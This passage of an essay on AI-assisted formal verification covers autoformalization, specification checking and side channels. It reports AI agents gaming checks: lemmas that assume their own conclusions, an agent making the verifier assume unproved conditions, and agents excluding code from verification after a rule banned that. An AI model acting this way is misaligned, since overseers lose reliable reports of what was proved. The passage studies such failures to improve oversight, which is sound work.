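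Default values are a practical danger. Lean also defines 1/0 to be 0, and anyone who reads a formal statement has to know such conventions. The impossibility result matters much less. It rules out a program that gives the right verdict on every text, but a cautious translator could require a proof that $n$ exists before using it. Such a translator would reject this text, along with some that are fine. Bastounis and colleagues expect a trustworthy translator to leave some cases undecided. Human mathematicians have to do the same, and they normally expect an author who defines a number to show that it exists.

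The failure reported at Meta has more to do with quality control than with the limits of computation. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Members of the Lean community soon examined the results. For one book, Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had Lean versions, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single accurate one. In the algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the proved results were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mainly on other AIs to check whether the translations were faithful.

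A textbook also leaves less room for error than the proof of a single theorem. When Lean accepts the final Fermat theorem, we know the intermediate statements were good enough to prove it. A textbook has no final theorem, and readers may use any of its definitions and results, so each has to be right.

### Misstatements in the MIP\*=RE proof

A project on the theorem MIP\*=RE shows in unusual detail how AI agents produce misstatements and what catches them. The theorem concerns a referee who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. By checking their replies, the referee can verify any "yes" answer that a computer could eventually confirm, including that a given program halts. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents formalised a central part of the proof in 63 days, writing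 all 126,367 lines of Lean.

In that part, the referee tests whether both provers answer according to the same polynomial. The theorem is that provers who pass with high probability must nearly be doing so. It was a natural theorem to check, because a gap in the analysis of an earlier test had affected several published results, including the original proof of MIP\*=RE.

Several early statements compiled but were useless. One lemma should have produced projectors, a kind of quantum measurement operator, close to a given measurement. The Lean version left out the closeness requirement, so an agent could satisfy it with a trivial projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space. The fault showed when the next stage of the proof needed the missing property. Another lemma should have shown that an operator equals a certain expression, but the agents had defined the operator as that expression,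 so the equality was true by definition. An early version of the main theorem assumed its own conclusion.

Agents can easily make this last mistake when a step is hard. If they add the step to a lemma's assumptions, the lemma compiles, but the step still has to be proved elsewhere. On 29 April, 114 of the 283 statements in the project's plan were still not fully formalised, yet the project looked almost finished because it contained only one gap marked `sorry`. After the May repairs restored the intended statements, the number of marked gaps rose from one to as many as ten. This was progress, because the gaps now showed how much remained to be proved.

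Sometimes the published paper was wrong. With $m$ variables, degree $d$, a field of $q$ elements and a failure probability of $\varepsilon$, the paper bounds the disagreement between the provers by

$$\nu = 100000\,k^2 m^4\left(\varepsilon^{1/40000} + (d/q)^{1/40000} + e^{-k/(2560000\,m^2)}\right)$$

where $k$ is a whole number of at least $md$. If $d = 0$, this condition allows $k = 0$, and then $\nu = 0$. The theorem as printed therefore promised perfect agreement even from provers who sometimes fail the test. The Lean version requires $k$ to be positive. It also requires $k \ge 400md$, because a later step needs this and a typographical error had changed the condition.

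A word-for-word translation of the paper would have been impossible to prove. Lu and colleagues had the agents write a note whenever the proof and the paper disagreed, and people decided whether to correct the proof or the paper. The agents wrote 25 notes. This procedure deals with the problem in the polynomial example, since the agents could not silently replace a faulty step and call the result a translation.

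The project also used automatic checks. One flagged any theorem whose assumptions repeated its conclusion, and another looked for names that suggested an unproved assumption. The second check was later run on old versions of the code. It flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May and none from 11 May onwards, the day the project adopted it. Such checks find only patterns someone has already thought of, and Lu and colleagues report that the agents kept finding new ways to pass without completing the intended mathematics. AI reviewers compared each change with the paper and caught many faults, but these reviewers could share the proving agents' bias towards any code that compiled.

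People do the final check by reading the theorem's statement. One of the original paper's authors audited the main theorem, and the team traced its definitions down to Lean's most basic notions. They also copied the theorem and every definition it depends on into a single file that needs only Mathlib. An outsider can read that file without reading the rest of the library, and Comparator confirms that the library proves exactly the theorem stated there. Axiom's classification would benefit from a similar file and audit, though a specialist would need some time to read its 5,600 lines of definitions.

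Thomas Vidick has since used the library to complete a full Lean proof of MIP\*=RE, in which the agents' theorem is one step. This was another test of the theorem, because if the agents had left its conclusion too weak, as they did with the early lemma about projectors, Vidick would probably have been unable to get past that step.

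## Who checks the specification when AI writes the code and the proof?

The agents that formalised part of MIP\*=RE had a published paper to work from, and one of its authors could audit the result. Programmers usually start with much less, such as a bug report or a sentence typed to a chatbot. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, while another might want 1, 3, 4, which leaves out any number that occurred twice. A typical language model writes a program that produces the first result without asking which one the user wants.

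A verifier can't settle this, because each program is correct against its own specification. A formal statement of what the user wants would be a second specification, which someone would have to check too. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

It therefore makes sense to ask the user, but in a form that most people can answer. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several programs for the same request and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. For the duplicates request, one question about the list above would be enough. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%, though the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also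 has a limitation. If all the programs are based on the same misunderstanding, their outputs won't differ, and TiCoder won't ask the user about it.

### Testing the specification

A test case consists of an input and an output that someone has confirmed as correct. Developers normally run tests on a program, but they can also try them on a specification before any program exists. The specification should accept every confirmed output, and it should reject the output once someone has altered it to make it wrong. In Lean, each of these checks can be a small theorem. This is Lahiri's specification for the user who wants 1, 3, 4, translated from Python, with two such theorems:

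```lean
def Spec (xs out : List Nat) : Prop :=
  (∀ x ∈ out, xs.count x = 1) ∧
  (∀ x ∈ xs, xs.count x = 1 → x ∈ out)

example : Spec [1,2,3,2,4] [1,3,4] := by unfold Spec; decide
example : ¬ Spec [1,2,3,2,4] [1,3] := by unfold Spec; decide
```

The first theorem says that the specification accepts the confirmed output, and the second that it rejects an output with the 4 missing. The command `decide` has Lean work out the answer by computation. Other altered outputs give mixed results:

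| Altered output | Does the specification reject it? |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes, because 2 occurs twice in the input |
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes, because 5 does not occur in the input |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | No |
| 4, 3, 1 | No |

The third row exposes a mistake. The specification accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, which still contains a duplicate, because it counts how often a number occurs in the input but not in the output. The last row shows a mistake only if the user cares about the order. Lahiri presents this specification as capturing what the second user meant, so even an expert can miss a gap in a two-line specification. Altered outputs reveal such a gap only if a person or program produces the right alteration.

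Lahiri describes a similar case that automatic testing did catch. An AI had written a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, but did not require every shared element to be in the result. The empty list therefore satisfied this specification, as it did the first specification of the lazy sorting program.

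Many specifications contain conditions such as "for every whole number", which Lean cannot check by trying every case, so someone has to find a proof for each test. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work by having an AI write a second version of the specification that Lean can run. After a single proof that the two versions agree on all valid inputs, they can run as many tests as they like.

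Researchers produced programs and two versions of each specification for 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and kept only those that passed the tests and satisfied several AI judges. Trying to prove that the two versions agreed still exposed errors in 31 problems. Experts then reviewed 300 problems and found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the programs correct revealed one more. In nine of these problems, both versions of the specification contained the same misunderstanding, so they agreed despite being wrong. About 7% of the reviewed problems needed correcting after passing every automatic check. LeetCode exercises have careful wording and ready-made tests, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably higher.

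Reviewers can also check a specification by testing whether it rejects faulty programs. For a bug fix, it should reject the old program, since otherwise it doesn't rule out the bug. It should also reject most versions of the corrected program with one operator changed, such as "less than" replaced by "at most".

The faulty program can also mislead whoever writes the specification. A model that sees the code may describe what the code does instead of what people wanted. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a tool for checking AI-written code must not assume that the code satisfies the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models written requirements together with incorrect C programs. Each model produced a correct specification for only about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5 made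 far fewer syntax errors than the other two, but its specifications were correct only slightly more often.

### Translating it back into English

People who can't read a formal specification can still read an English description of it. But the description is not much use if the model that writes it is also given the requirement the specification is supposed to express. Amster and colleagues therefore designed their tool, claimcheck, so that one model translates the specification into English without access to the requirement. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement and reports any difference.

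In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the specification defines the result as `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which in the language Dafny means everything except the last element. The first model, which is not shown the requirement, describes an operation that removes the last element, and the second flags the mismatch. When Amster and colleagues gave the first model the requirement as well, the share of bad specifications that the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

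The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs, each made up of a requirement and a formal statement in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful statements accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones caught. claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, or between 83.0% and 88.9% when it was also given a list of harmless rewordings and common errors.

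Most of the improvement over the better-informed single model came from fewer false alarms. For Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%, so an overseer worried mainly about accepting a wrong specification would do better with the single model. Claimcheck's advantage also nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Amster and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier comparison, on Lean statements written by models and labelled by people, was unfavourable to back-translation. Translating back into English is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it beats a good model reading both texts is weak.

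These results don't measure how often AI-written specifications are wrong, because nearly all the unfaithful statements came from deliberate changes such as negating a theorem or altering a number. For errors that weren't introduced deliberately, Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark of verified programs. When its developers went through the specifications themselves, they judged roughly one in ten too weak, and about one in six more to be a poor rendering of the task. Such errors pass verification, as did all 182 defective examples in the Dafny part of claimcheck's benchmark.

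### What a correct specification is worth

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a specification helps with real software. They took 500 reported issues from Python projects, each with a fix that the developers had accepted and a set of tests hidden from the AI. In one issue, the plotting library matplotlib cut off part of some histograms. The specification for the fix requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each of the box's four sides to touch a point.

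Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since superseded, passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 issues (85.0%) without help. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which Claude's fix behaved differently from the accepted one. Only 58.2% of the issues had a fix that also survived this search. The search therefore overturned 134 of the 425 passing fixes, or nearly a third. Ma and colleagues say that it overturned 26.8% of the passing fixes, but that figure is the share of all 500 issues.

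The tests clearly missed a great deal. However, the auditors found these differences by writing more tests, so the figure does not directly measure what verification catches. A difference from the accepted fix is also not necessarily a defect, because a vague report may allow either behaviour.

When Claude received a correct specification, it passed the hidden tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of the issues, depending on the verification tool. Some of this gain came from knowing which functions to change, which alone raised the figure to 88.2%. The specification itself added about another seven points. AI agents had written it with access to the accepted fix and the hidden tests, so it could settle details that the issue report left open. A good specification should settle such details, but for new work nobody has an accepted fix to consult.

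A specification in structured English raised the pass rate further, to 97.8%, but the auditors' search reduced it to 80.0%. With formal specifications, 93.6% to 95.0% also passed verification. The 80.0% is still far above the unaided 58.2%, which contradicts Ma and colleagues' claim that the English version "confers none of the improvement that a formal one does". The formal version may well be better still, but the comparison is imprecise because a verifier checked the formal group against the specification, while AI auditors searched the English group for differences from the accepted fix.

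Writing its own specifications did not improve Claude's pass rate on the hidden tests. The rate was between 83.8% and 85.6%, about the same as without specifications, even though nearly all the programs that passed the tests also met the specifications Claude had written. Because this result again depends on the hidden tests, it cannot show whether writing specifications removed defects that those tests miss.

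A separate audit explains the lack of improvement. Only 56% of Claude's specifications passed, and the most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out some of the behaviour the issue required. The functions a specification did cover were mostly right. Claude's specification failed the audit 92.3% of the time when its fix failed the hidden tests, and 50.5% of the time when the fix passed. The auditors were also AI models, so these percentages are estimates.

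Ma and colleagues also tried their tools on 266 larger changes. For 22 of them, none of the tools could build a specification. Most of those 22 only renamed or moved code, which may matter a good deal to the developers who requested it but doesn't affect the inputs and outputs that this kind of specification describes.

### What people read in three agent-built projects

In three projects from 2026, AI wrote almost everything and people focused on the specifications. The proofs covered different things in each project, so different faults went undetected.

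*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own verifier. The software includes encryption algorithms, network protocols and a chat client. Apart from one hash map, agents wrote all of it, including the specifications. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions. Philipp reviewed the specifications and chose between designs, but wrote no code or proofs. Supervising three of the components took about 16 hours.

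Two serious faults passed every proof. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, comes in several sizes, and the agent's code always packed two bits into each number. This is correct only for the smallest size. Published test values for the larger sizes exposed the error. The other fault was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each encryption key from the formula on the left, and the agent used the one on the right:

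$$\mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \mathit{id}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \mathit{id})$$

Here $K$ is the shared secret, $H$ identifies the exchange that produced it, the letter $X$ specifies which key to make, and $\mathit{id}$ identifies the session. The opening exchange succeeded because it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, failed. If the agents had tested their software only against itself, both sides would have made the same wrong keys and could have decrypted each other's messages.

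For FrodoKEM and SSH, the agents had proved only that the code would not cause run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. The proofs included no specification of what the output should be. Philipp calls the FrodoKEM case a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is closer to a missing specification. The label "verified" covered much weaker claims for these components than for the AES encryption code, which had a proof of functional correctness.

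Philipp also caught an agent using a command that makes the verifier assume a condition it could not prove. After a rule prohibited this, agents excluded some code from verification instead. As with libcrux, someone has to check which code the proofs cover.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes five weeks in which one researcher directed five AI agents as they proved mathematical theorems in Lean and built a compiler, a small system for running several tasks, and a processor design. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, read the statements and designs but none of the proofs. The method starts with a written objective. An AI criticises it, then interviews the person about anything unclear. The answers become requirements, with criteria for success, before any agent starts on the specification.

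The agents also produce "certificates", which restate a specification in simpler terms. Lean checks that the specification implies the certificate. If $P$ is the program, $S$ its specification and $S'$ the certificate, then

$$P \text{ meets } S \;\;\text{and}\;\; S \Rightarrow S', \;\;\text{so}\;\; P \text{ meets } S'$$

A reader who understands $S'$ can rely on it without reading $S$. This is a good idea because it lets people avoid most of the technical definitions. But a certificate may omit part of the specification. For example, "The output is in increasing order" follows from both the full specification of sorting and the faulty one, so a reader cannot tell from it which one the agents proved.

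The faults that got through are hard to identify. During the mathematical work, the agents' numbered log of mistakes they had caught reached 256, and some were errors in statements. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but that does not rule out incorrect statements. In the design submitted in August, only 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from Lean-checked work. Agents wrote the rest directly in a hardware language. The chips should arrive in May 2027, so nobody has tested one yet.

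*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies the approach to solvers, programs that search for a solution to a logical formula. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it. If it reports that none exists, it has to supply a step-by-step proof, because there is no solution to check. AI agents built the programs that check these proofs. A person reviewed the specifications, and the agents implementing them were then not allowed to change them. No one read the other code or the proofs.

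The most instructive failure was in the specification of AIR, an internal language of the verifier Verus. AI reviewers, working separately from the agents that wrote the specification, reviewed it six times. Four of the reviews found serious faults, although the system's own validator had reported complete success each time. In the fourth, the reviewer constructed a file that two parts of the system read differently, so the system certified a false result. These reviewers succeeded because they had to produce a concrete counterexample, not just an opinion. But nearly all the agents used the same model, so Philipp accepts that author and reviewer could share a mistake.

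Philipp also tested the specifications by making 492 small changes to verified code. The verifier rejected 396 of the altered programs. Of the 96 it accepted, 32 differed only in that a checker rejected more proofs than before. The specification is designed to permit this, much as CompCert's theorem permits a compiler that rejects every program, and it makes the checker less convenient but no less safe. An altered program that passes therefore doesn't always indicate a bad specification, so somebody has to look at each one.

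A solver can produce a valid proof for the wrong problem. Sundance, one of the solvers Philipp examined, was told to assume that $x = 1$, withdraw that assumption, and then check whether $x$ could be 2. It ignored the withdrawal and reported that there was no solution, with a correct proof that $x$ cannot be both 1 and 2, which the verified checker accepted. To prevent this, a checker has to read the original input itself, and the code that reads it becomes part of the trusted base.

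In all three projects, a person still had some idea of what each specification was for. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) instead has AI study a codebase, write the specifications and prove theorems, with almost no human work. Across three codebases, this produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are valuable whoever wrote the specifications, because a developer can confirm each one. But until someone compares the theorems with what the software is supposed to do, they show only that the software matches an AI's description of it.

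### Would machine-readable standards help?

After the FrodoKEM and SSH faults, Philipp proposed that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the English text. An agent that swapped two fields would then be left with a condition it could not prove, but only if it had to prove that its code met the specification, which nobody had required for either component. With that requirement, Philipp's proposal is probably the best remedy for software that implements a standard. Every developer would use the same specification, so it would get the kind of scrutiny that CompCert's has had.

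Lahiri reports that a system called 3DGen uses AI to translate the English standards for 20 network formats into a formal language, from which a compiler generates code that reads data in those formats. The translation still needs checking, but once it is right, nobody has to write the code separately.

Formal standards can contain mistakes too, as the specification of ML-KEM in libcrux did. Philipp's agents found that SMT-LIB, the standard language for solver input, defines one operation with a misplaced parenthesis. Its definition of another, read literally, disagrees with the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs. And most software implements no standard, because nobody will publish an official specification for something like one company's invoicing system.

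### How much is there to read?

People who recommend reading specifications instead of code usually assume that specifications are shorter. Philipp's figures for the solver project support this overall. A person had about 5,100 lines of specification to review, and the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of code and proofs. But the ratio varies a good deal between components:

| What the component handles | Lines of specification | Total lines of code and proof | Total per line of specification |
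|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about true-or-false formulas | 302 | 9,085 | 30 |
| Proofs about formulas with arithmetic and other theories | 1,600 | 60,532 | 38 |
| Proofs about logic programs | 1,301 | 43,014 | 33 |
| Fixed-width and floating-point numbers | 895 | 12,503 | 14 |
| The AIR language | 986 | 4,347 | 4 |

The AIR specification saved the least reading and also failed four reviews. One case doesn't establish a rule, but the two may be connected. A specification of a whole language, like a program, has many clauses that affect one another, so a reader can't judge them one at a time. By contrast, the core specification for true-or-false formulas takes 26 lines of Isabelle.

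The table also leaves out code that nobody proved or read. The programs that read input files and print results come to as many as 8,500 lines, more than all the specifications together. When Philipp's agents put 18 deliberate faults into one of these programs, its original tests missed 15, including a mix-up between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to". The agents had to add 101 tests to catch them all.

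Hickey's certificates take 1,884 lines, about one-eleventh as many as the roughly 20,300 lines of Lean for the compiler, the application software and the chip tools. For everyday changes, reading the specification instead of the code may save nothing. An average fix in the collection that Ma and colleagues used changes 14 lines. Their specification for the histogram fix is roughly as long as the loop that satisfies it, and far more programmers can read a loop than a formula with nested quantifiers. Proving that code meets such a specification can still be worthwhile, but it saves little reading.

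A very short specification has a different problem, as a banking example shows. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, had an AI write a program for transferring money between accounts and proved, in an ordinary mathematical proof, that no transfer changes the total:

$$\sum_{a} B'(a) = \sum_{a} B(a)$$

Here $B(a)$ is the balance of account $a$ before the transfer and $B'(a)$ the balance after it. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 lines to 265, but this formula stayed the same because it covers so little of what the program does. The AI also wrote a more detailed contract for transfers, which named the user making the payment but did not require that user to own the account. Any user could therefore have spent another user's money, and the total would still have been correct.

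The proof could not expose this omission, because it did not depend on who owned the accounts. Reading a specification is also a poor way to find omissions unless the reader has something to compare it with. Code that takes money from the wrong account must contain an instruction to do so, but a specification can allow the theft without mentioning it. Omission was also the most common fault in Claude's own specifications, so reviewers need an independently written list of requirements, preferably one made before the AI starts work. Farchi found the missing condition on review, and the original English description did say that the payer must own the account.

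## What can a correct program still leak?

The banking contract went wrong because it left out a condition on the output. But a program can leak information even when its specification gives the right output for every input. Functional correctness relates inputs to outputs and does not cover how long the program takes, which parts of memory it reads or how much power it draws. An attacker may be able to learn secrets from any of these, which are called side channels.

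A password check makes a good example:

```lean
def check : List Char → List Char → Bool
  | [], [] => true
  | p :: ps, g :: gs => if p = g then check ps gs else false
  | _, _ => false
```

The program compares the password with a guess, one character at a time, and stops at the first difference. It returns "true" exactly when the two are equal, so it meets the obvious specification. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins with the right character, because it goes on to check the second.

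Suppose the password has eight characters, each of them one of the 95 that an ordinary English keyboard can type. An attacker who learns only whether a guess was right may have to try every password. An attacker who can also time the check can find the first character by trying all 95 and keeping the slowest, then do the same for the second, and so on. In the worst case the two attacks take

$$95^8 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{15} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 8 \times 95 = 760$$

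guesses. At a thousand guesses a second, that is about 210,000 years against less than one second. Real timings are noisy, but even if the attacker had to repeat each guess a thousand times, the second attack would take under 13 minutes.

The remedy is to compare all the characters every time before giving the answer. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) present both versions in assembly language and note that they are functionally equivalent. So no specification of the output, however complete, can accept the safe version and reject the leaky one.

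These attacks are practical. *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paul Kocher published the first ones in 1996, recovering secret keys by timing a step in RSA and other cryptographic systems. Other researchers later used timing to recover keys from the OpenSSL library over a network.

### Comparing two runs

The property that the leaky check lacks is a form of noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced. A program has it if changing the secrets never changes what an observer can see. Write $O(x, s)$ for what the observer sees when the program runs with public input $x$ and secret $s$. Then

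$$\forall x, s_1, s_2.\;\; O(x, s_1) = O(x, s_2)$$

Constant-time code satisfies this condition when $O$ lists every branch the program takes and every memory address it reads or writes. The name is misleading, since the definition does not mention time and the program may still take longer on a longer public input. But if the branches and addresses are the same for two secrets, the running time should be too.

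A password check needs a slightly weaker condition, because anyone who tries a guess finds out whether it was right. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) lets a login program's list depend on the username and on whether the attempt was correct, but on nothing else about the password. The leaky check does not meet even this condition. If the guess is "cat", it stops at the second character when the password is "cow" and at the first when the password is "dog", although the guess is wrong both times.

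These properties need a different kind of proof. A single bad run would refute the claim that a program's output is in order, so a proof can take one arbitrary run and show that its output is in order. A single run can't violate noninterference, because whether it leaks anything depends on what the program would do in other runs. For example, stopping at the second character leaks something only if another password would have made the program stop elsewhere. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) classes noninterference as a hyperproperty, which is a property of sets of runs.

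The proof therefore has to compare two runs side by side. It defines when two program states look the same to the observer, then shows that one step from each of two such states produces the same observation and leads to states that also look the same. Induction extends this to whole runs. For the leaky check, the proof fails at the `if`, where two states that differ only in the password can take different branches.

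Mazzucato and colleagues developed a logic for such paired proofs and applied it to routines in s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of arithmetic for cryptography. The library already had 860,000 lines of proofs covering 1,013 functional properties, but constant time needed separate proofs. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) tests how well language models write proofs about this library. It so far covers only functional correctness, so a model could do very well on it without being able to prove that any code is constant-time.

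The distinction between one run and two is less rigid than it looks. Conoly and colleagues restate constant time as a claim about each run separately. With $L(x, s)$ for the list of branches and addresses, it is

$$\exists f.\; \forall x, s.\;\; L(x, s) = f(x)$$

A single function $f$ must predict the list from the public input alone, whatever the secret $s$ is. The quantifiers put $f$ before $s$, so two runs with the same public input must still produce the same list, even if their secrets differ. If $f$ could be chosen after $s$, it could have the secret built into it, and the leaky check would pass. This form has the advantage of fitting the tools people already use for ordinary correctness proofs.

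### What compilers do to constant-time code

Programmers avoid branching on secrets by using arithmetic instead. To choose between $x$ and $y$ according to a secret bit, they make a mask $m$, which is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and compute

$$r = (y \;\mathrm{AND}\; m)\;\mathrm{OR}\;(x \;\mathrm{AND}\; \mathrm{NOT}\; m)$$

An optimising compiler may recognise this as a choice between two values and replace it with a branch. The result is the same, so the compiler is correct by the usual standard. CompCert's theorem would also permit the branch, since the theorem covers only observable behaviour.

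Bhargavan warns libcrux users that "clever compilers" can turn constant-time code into branching code, and says Cryspen relies on careful coding to reduce the risk. Cryspen does not prove that the compiled library resists side-channel attacks, and it asks anyone seriously worried about them to get in touch before using libcrux.

Compilers have introduced potential leaks into real cryptographic libraries. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight such libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran the binaries with different secret keys and checked whether the branches taken or the memory addresses accessed changed. Among the 5,716 binaries, 429 (7.5%) had branches on secrets that the compiler had introduced, and in 368 (6.4%) the compiler had made memory addresses depend on secrets. These problems affected five of the eight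 libraries.

One was HACL\*, whose source code had been proved free of such leaks. LLVM replaced a mask in its elliptic-curve code with branches on two types of processor and with secret-dependent addresses on two others. The most common processors were less affected than the rest, some of the leaks may be impossible to exploit, and the libraries date from March 2023. But newer compilers tended to introduce more leaks than old ones, so upgrading the compiler can add leaks to a program even if its source was proved free of them and hasn't changed.

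A better solution is a compiler with a proof that it preserves constant time. Barthe reports such proofs for a slightly modified CompCert and for the compiler of Jasmin, a language designed for cryptography. Conoly and colleagues say that earlier work on CompCert covered 17 of its 20 passes. They added a proof for the compiler of Bedrock2, a language similar to C. Their proof extends to RISC-V machine code, but not to the processor that runs it.

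The simplest version of their argument is short. For each pass of the compiler, they find a function $g$ that computes the compiled program's list from the source program's list:

$$L_{\text{compiled}} = g(L_{\text{source}})$$

If two secrets produce the same list in the source program, they must also produce the same list in the compiled program. A compiler pass that turned masks into branches would fail this test. The source program's list does not contain the secret bit, so no function of that list could determine which way the new branch goes.

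A compiler can also remove leaks that are already in the source. Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) added a pass to CompCert that finds branches on secrets and replaces them with code that does the work of both sides. They then estimated the best and worst running times of a decryption routine under several models of the processor:

| Model of the processor | Before, thousands of cycles | After, thousands of cycles |
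|---|---|---|
| Every instruction takes one cycle | 64.1 to 105.6 | 200.1 |
| Memory accesses go through a data cache | 142.7 to 335.5 | 452.0 to 556.1 |
| Multiplication takes 2 to 7 cycles | 18.9 to 38.5 | 63.8 to 69.6 |

The running time is constant in the simplest model but varies in the other two, partly because the routine looks up table entries at secret positions and the new pass does not change those lookups. Ganz and colleagues handled them separately by making each lookup read from every part of the table. The variation in multiplication time is harder to blame on the program, because the usual definition of constant time covers only branches and addresses.

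### Caches and Spectre

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and programs on the same processor often share one. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and time reading the data back. Where a read is slow, the other program has pushed out the spy's data, which reveals roughly which addresses that program used. Constant-time code is a good defence because the addresses it uses do not depend on secret data.

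The Spectre attacks get round this defence. To save time, a modern processor guesses which way a branch will go and carries on, then cancels the results if the guess was wrong. Consider this fragment, in which the array `a` holds `n` public numbers and the attacker chooses `i`:

```c
if (i < n) {
    v = a[i];
    w = b[v];
}
```

This program is constant-time by the ordinary definition, since every address depends only on public data. If `i` is too large, the program should skip both reads, but if the processor wrongly predicts that `i` is small enough, it reads whatever lies beyond the end of `a`, which may be part of a key, and uses that value as a position in `b`. It soon cancels both reads, but the entry from `b` stays in the cache, and its position reveals the secret value. A proof of constant time remains valid because these reads never happen in the processor model it uses.

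Researchers responded by changing the model. Speculative constant time extends the old definition to runs in which the processor guesses wrongly (*Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, 2025). In the version Priya (2026) uses in *VellSSLH*, the attacker decides which branches the processor guesses wrongly, and the observations still must not depend on the secrets.

Priya's tool protects C programs by adding a flag $m$, which is zero while the program is on the right path and becomes all ones after a wrong guess. Before a value $v$ can reach a place where an observer might learn it, the program computes

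$$\mathrm{protect}(v, m) = v \;\mathrm{OR}\; m$$

This leaves $v$ unchanged on the right path and gives all ones on a wrong path, whatever $v$ was. Priya proved in Rocq that any program the tool's checker accepts is speculatively constant-time. The protection slowed one standard key-exchange routine by only 1.86%.

The proof applies to LLVM's intermediate language, which a compiler must still turn into machine code. During that step, the compiler sometimes runs out of registers and moves values to memory. If it moved the flag, a wrong guess by the processor could bring back an old zero and switch off the protection. Priya changed the compiler to keep the flag in a register, but the Rocq proof does not cover this change. According to *dfence* (2026), proving that a compiler preserves speculative constant time is "still an active research topic".

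### Time protection in seL4

The proofs about seL4 show that it can keep programs from passing each other information through memory, but they don't cover timing. Qian Ge and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Time Protection* (2018). The operating system gives each program its own share of the large caches. The small caches inside the processor core can't be divided, so the operating system empties them whenever it switches programs. Emptying a cache takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, which would itself leak information, so the system waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

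Proving that this works does not require predicting how long anything takes, because two programs that never share any hardware state that affects speed can't influence each other's timing. But processors reorder memory accesses in ways their makers do not disclose. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) handle this by considering the set of all addresses that a program might touch. As long as that set stays inside the program's own share, the order of accesses doesn't matter.

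Closing every channel that leaks information depends on the hardware having the right instructions. According to Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no way to clear some of their internal state, so the operating system could not close all the channels. A RISC-V research platform now has the missing instructions.

The proof is also unfinished. In 2019, *Can We Prove Time Protection?* predicted that a proof would be possible for suitable hardware. Sison's September 2026 slides, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, described the work as still in progress. The original plan had broken many of seL4's existing proofs. More than 685 breakages remained after the first repairs, and the team switched to a different approach. The planned theorem covers programs that are completely isolated from each other on a single core,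 a much more restrictive setup than most computers use.

### Choices that a specification leaves open

A program can also leak information through its ordinary output if its specification allows more than one output. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator that is allowed to return any integer. A version that returns the value of a secret variable meets this specification.

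In general, suppose that for a given public input the specification allows $k$ different outputs. Write $S$ for the secret and $Y$ for the output. The information that $Y$ carries about $S$ cannot exceed the uncertainty in $Y$ itself, which is greatest when all $k$ outputs are equally likely:

$$I(S; Y) \;\le\; H(Y) \;\le\; \log_2 k$$

When a program sorts customers by surname, for instance, the order of two people called Jones can carry one bit. Ten Joneses can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, enough to carry almost 22 bits, and 35 Joneses could carry a 128-bit encryption key. These limits apply to each run, so repeated runs can reveal more. Testing the output against the specification would not detect the leak, since all these orders are correct.

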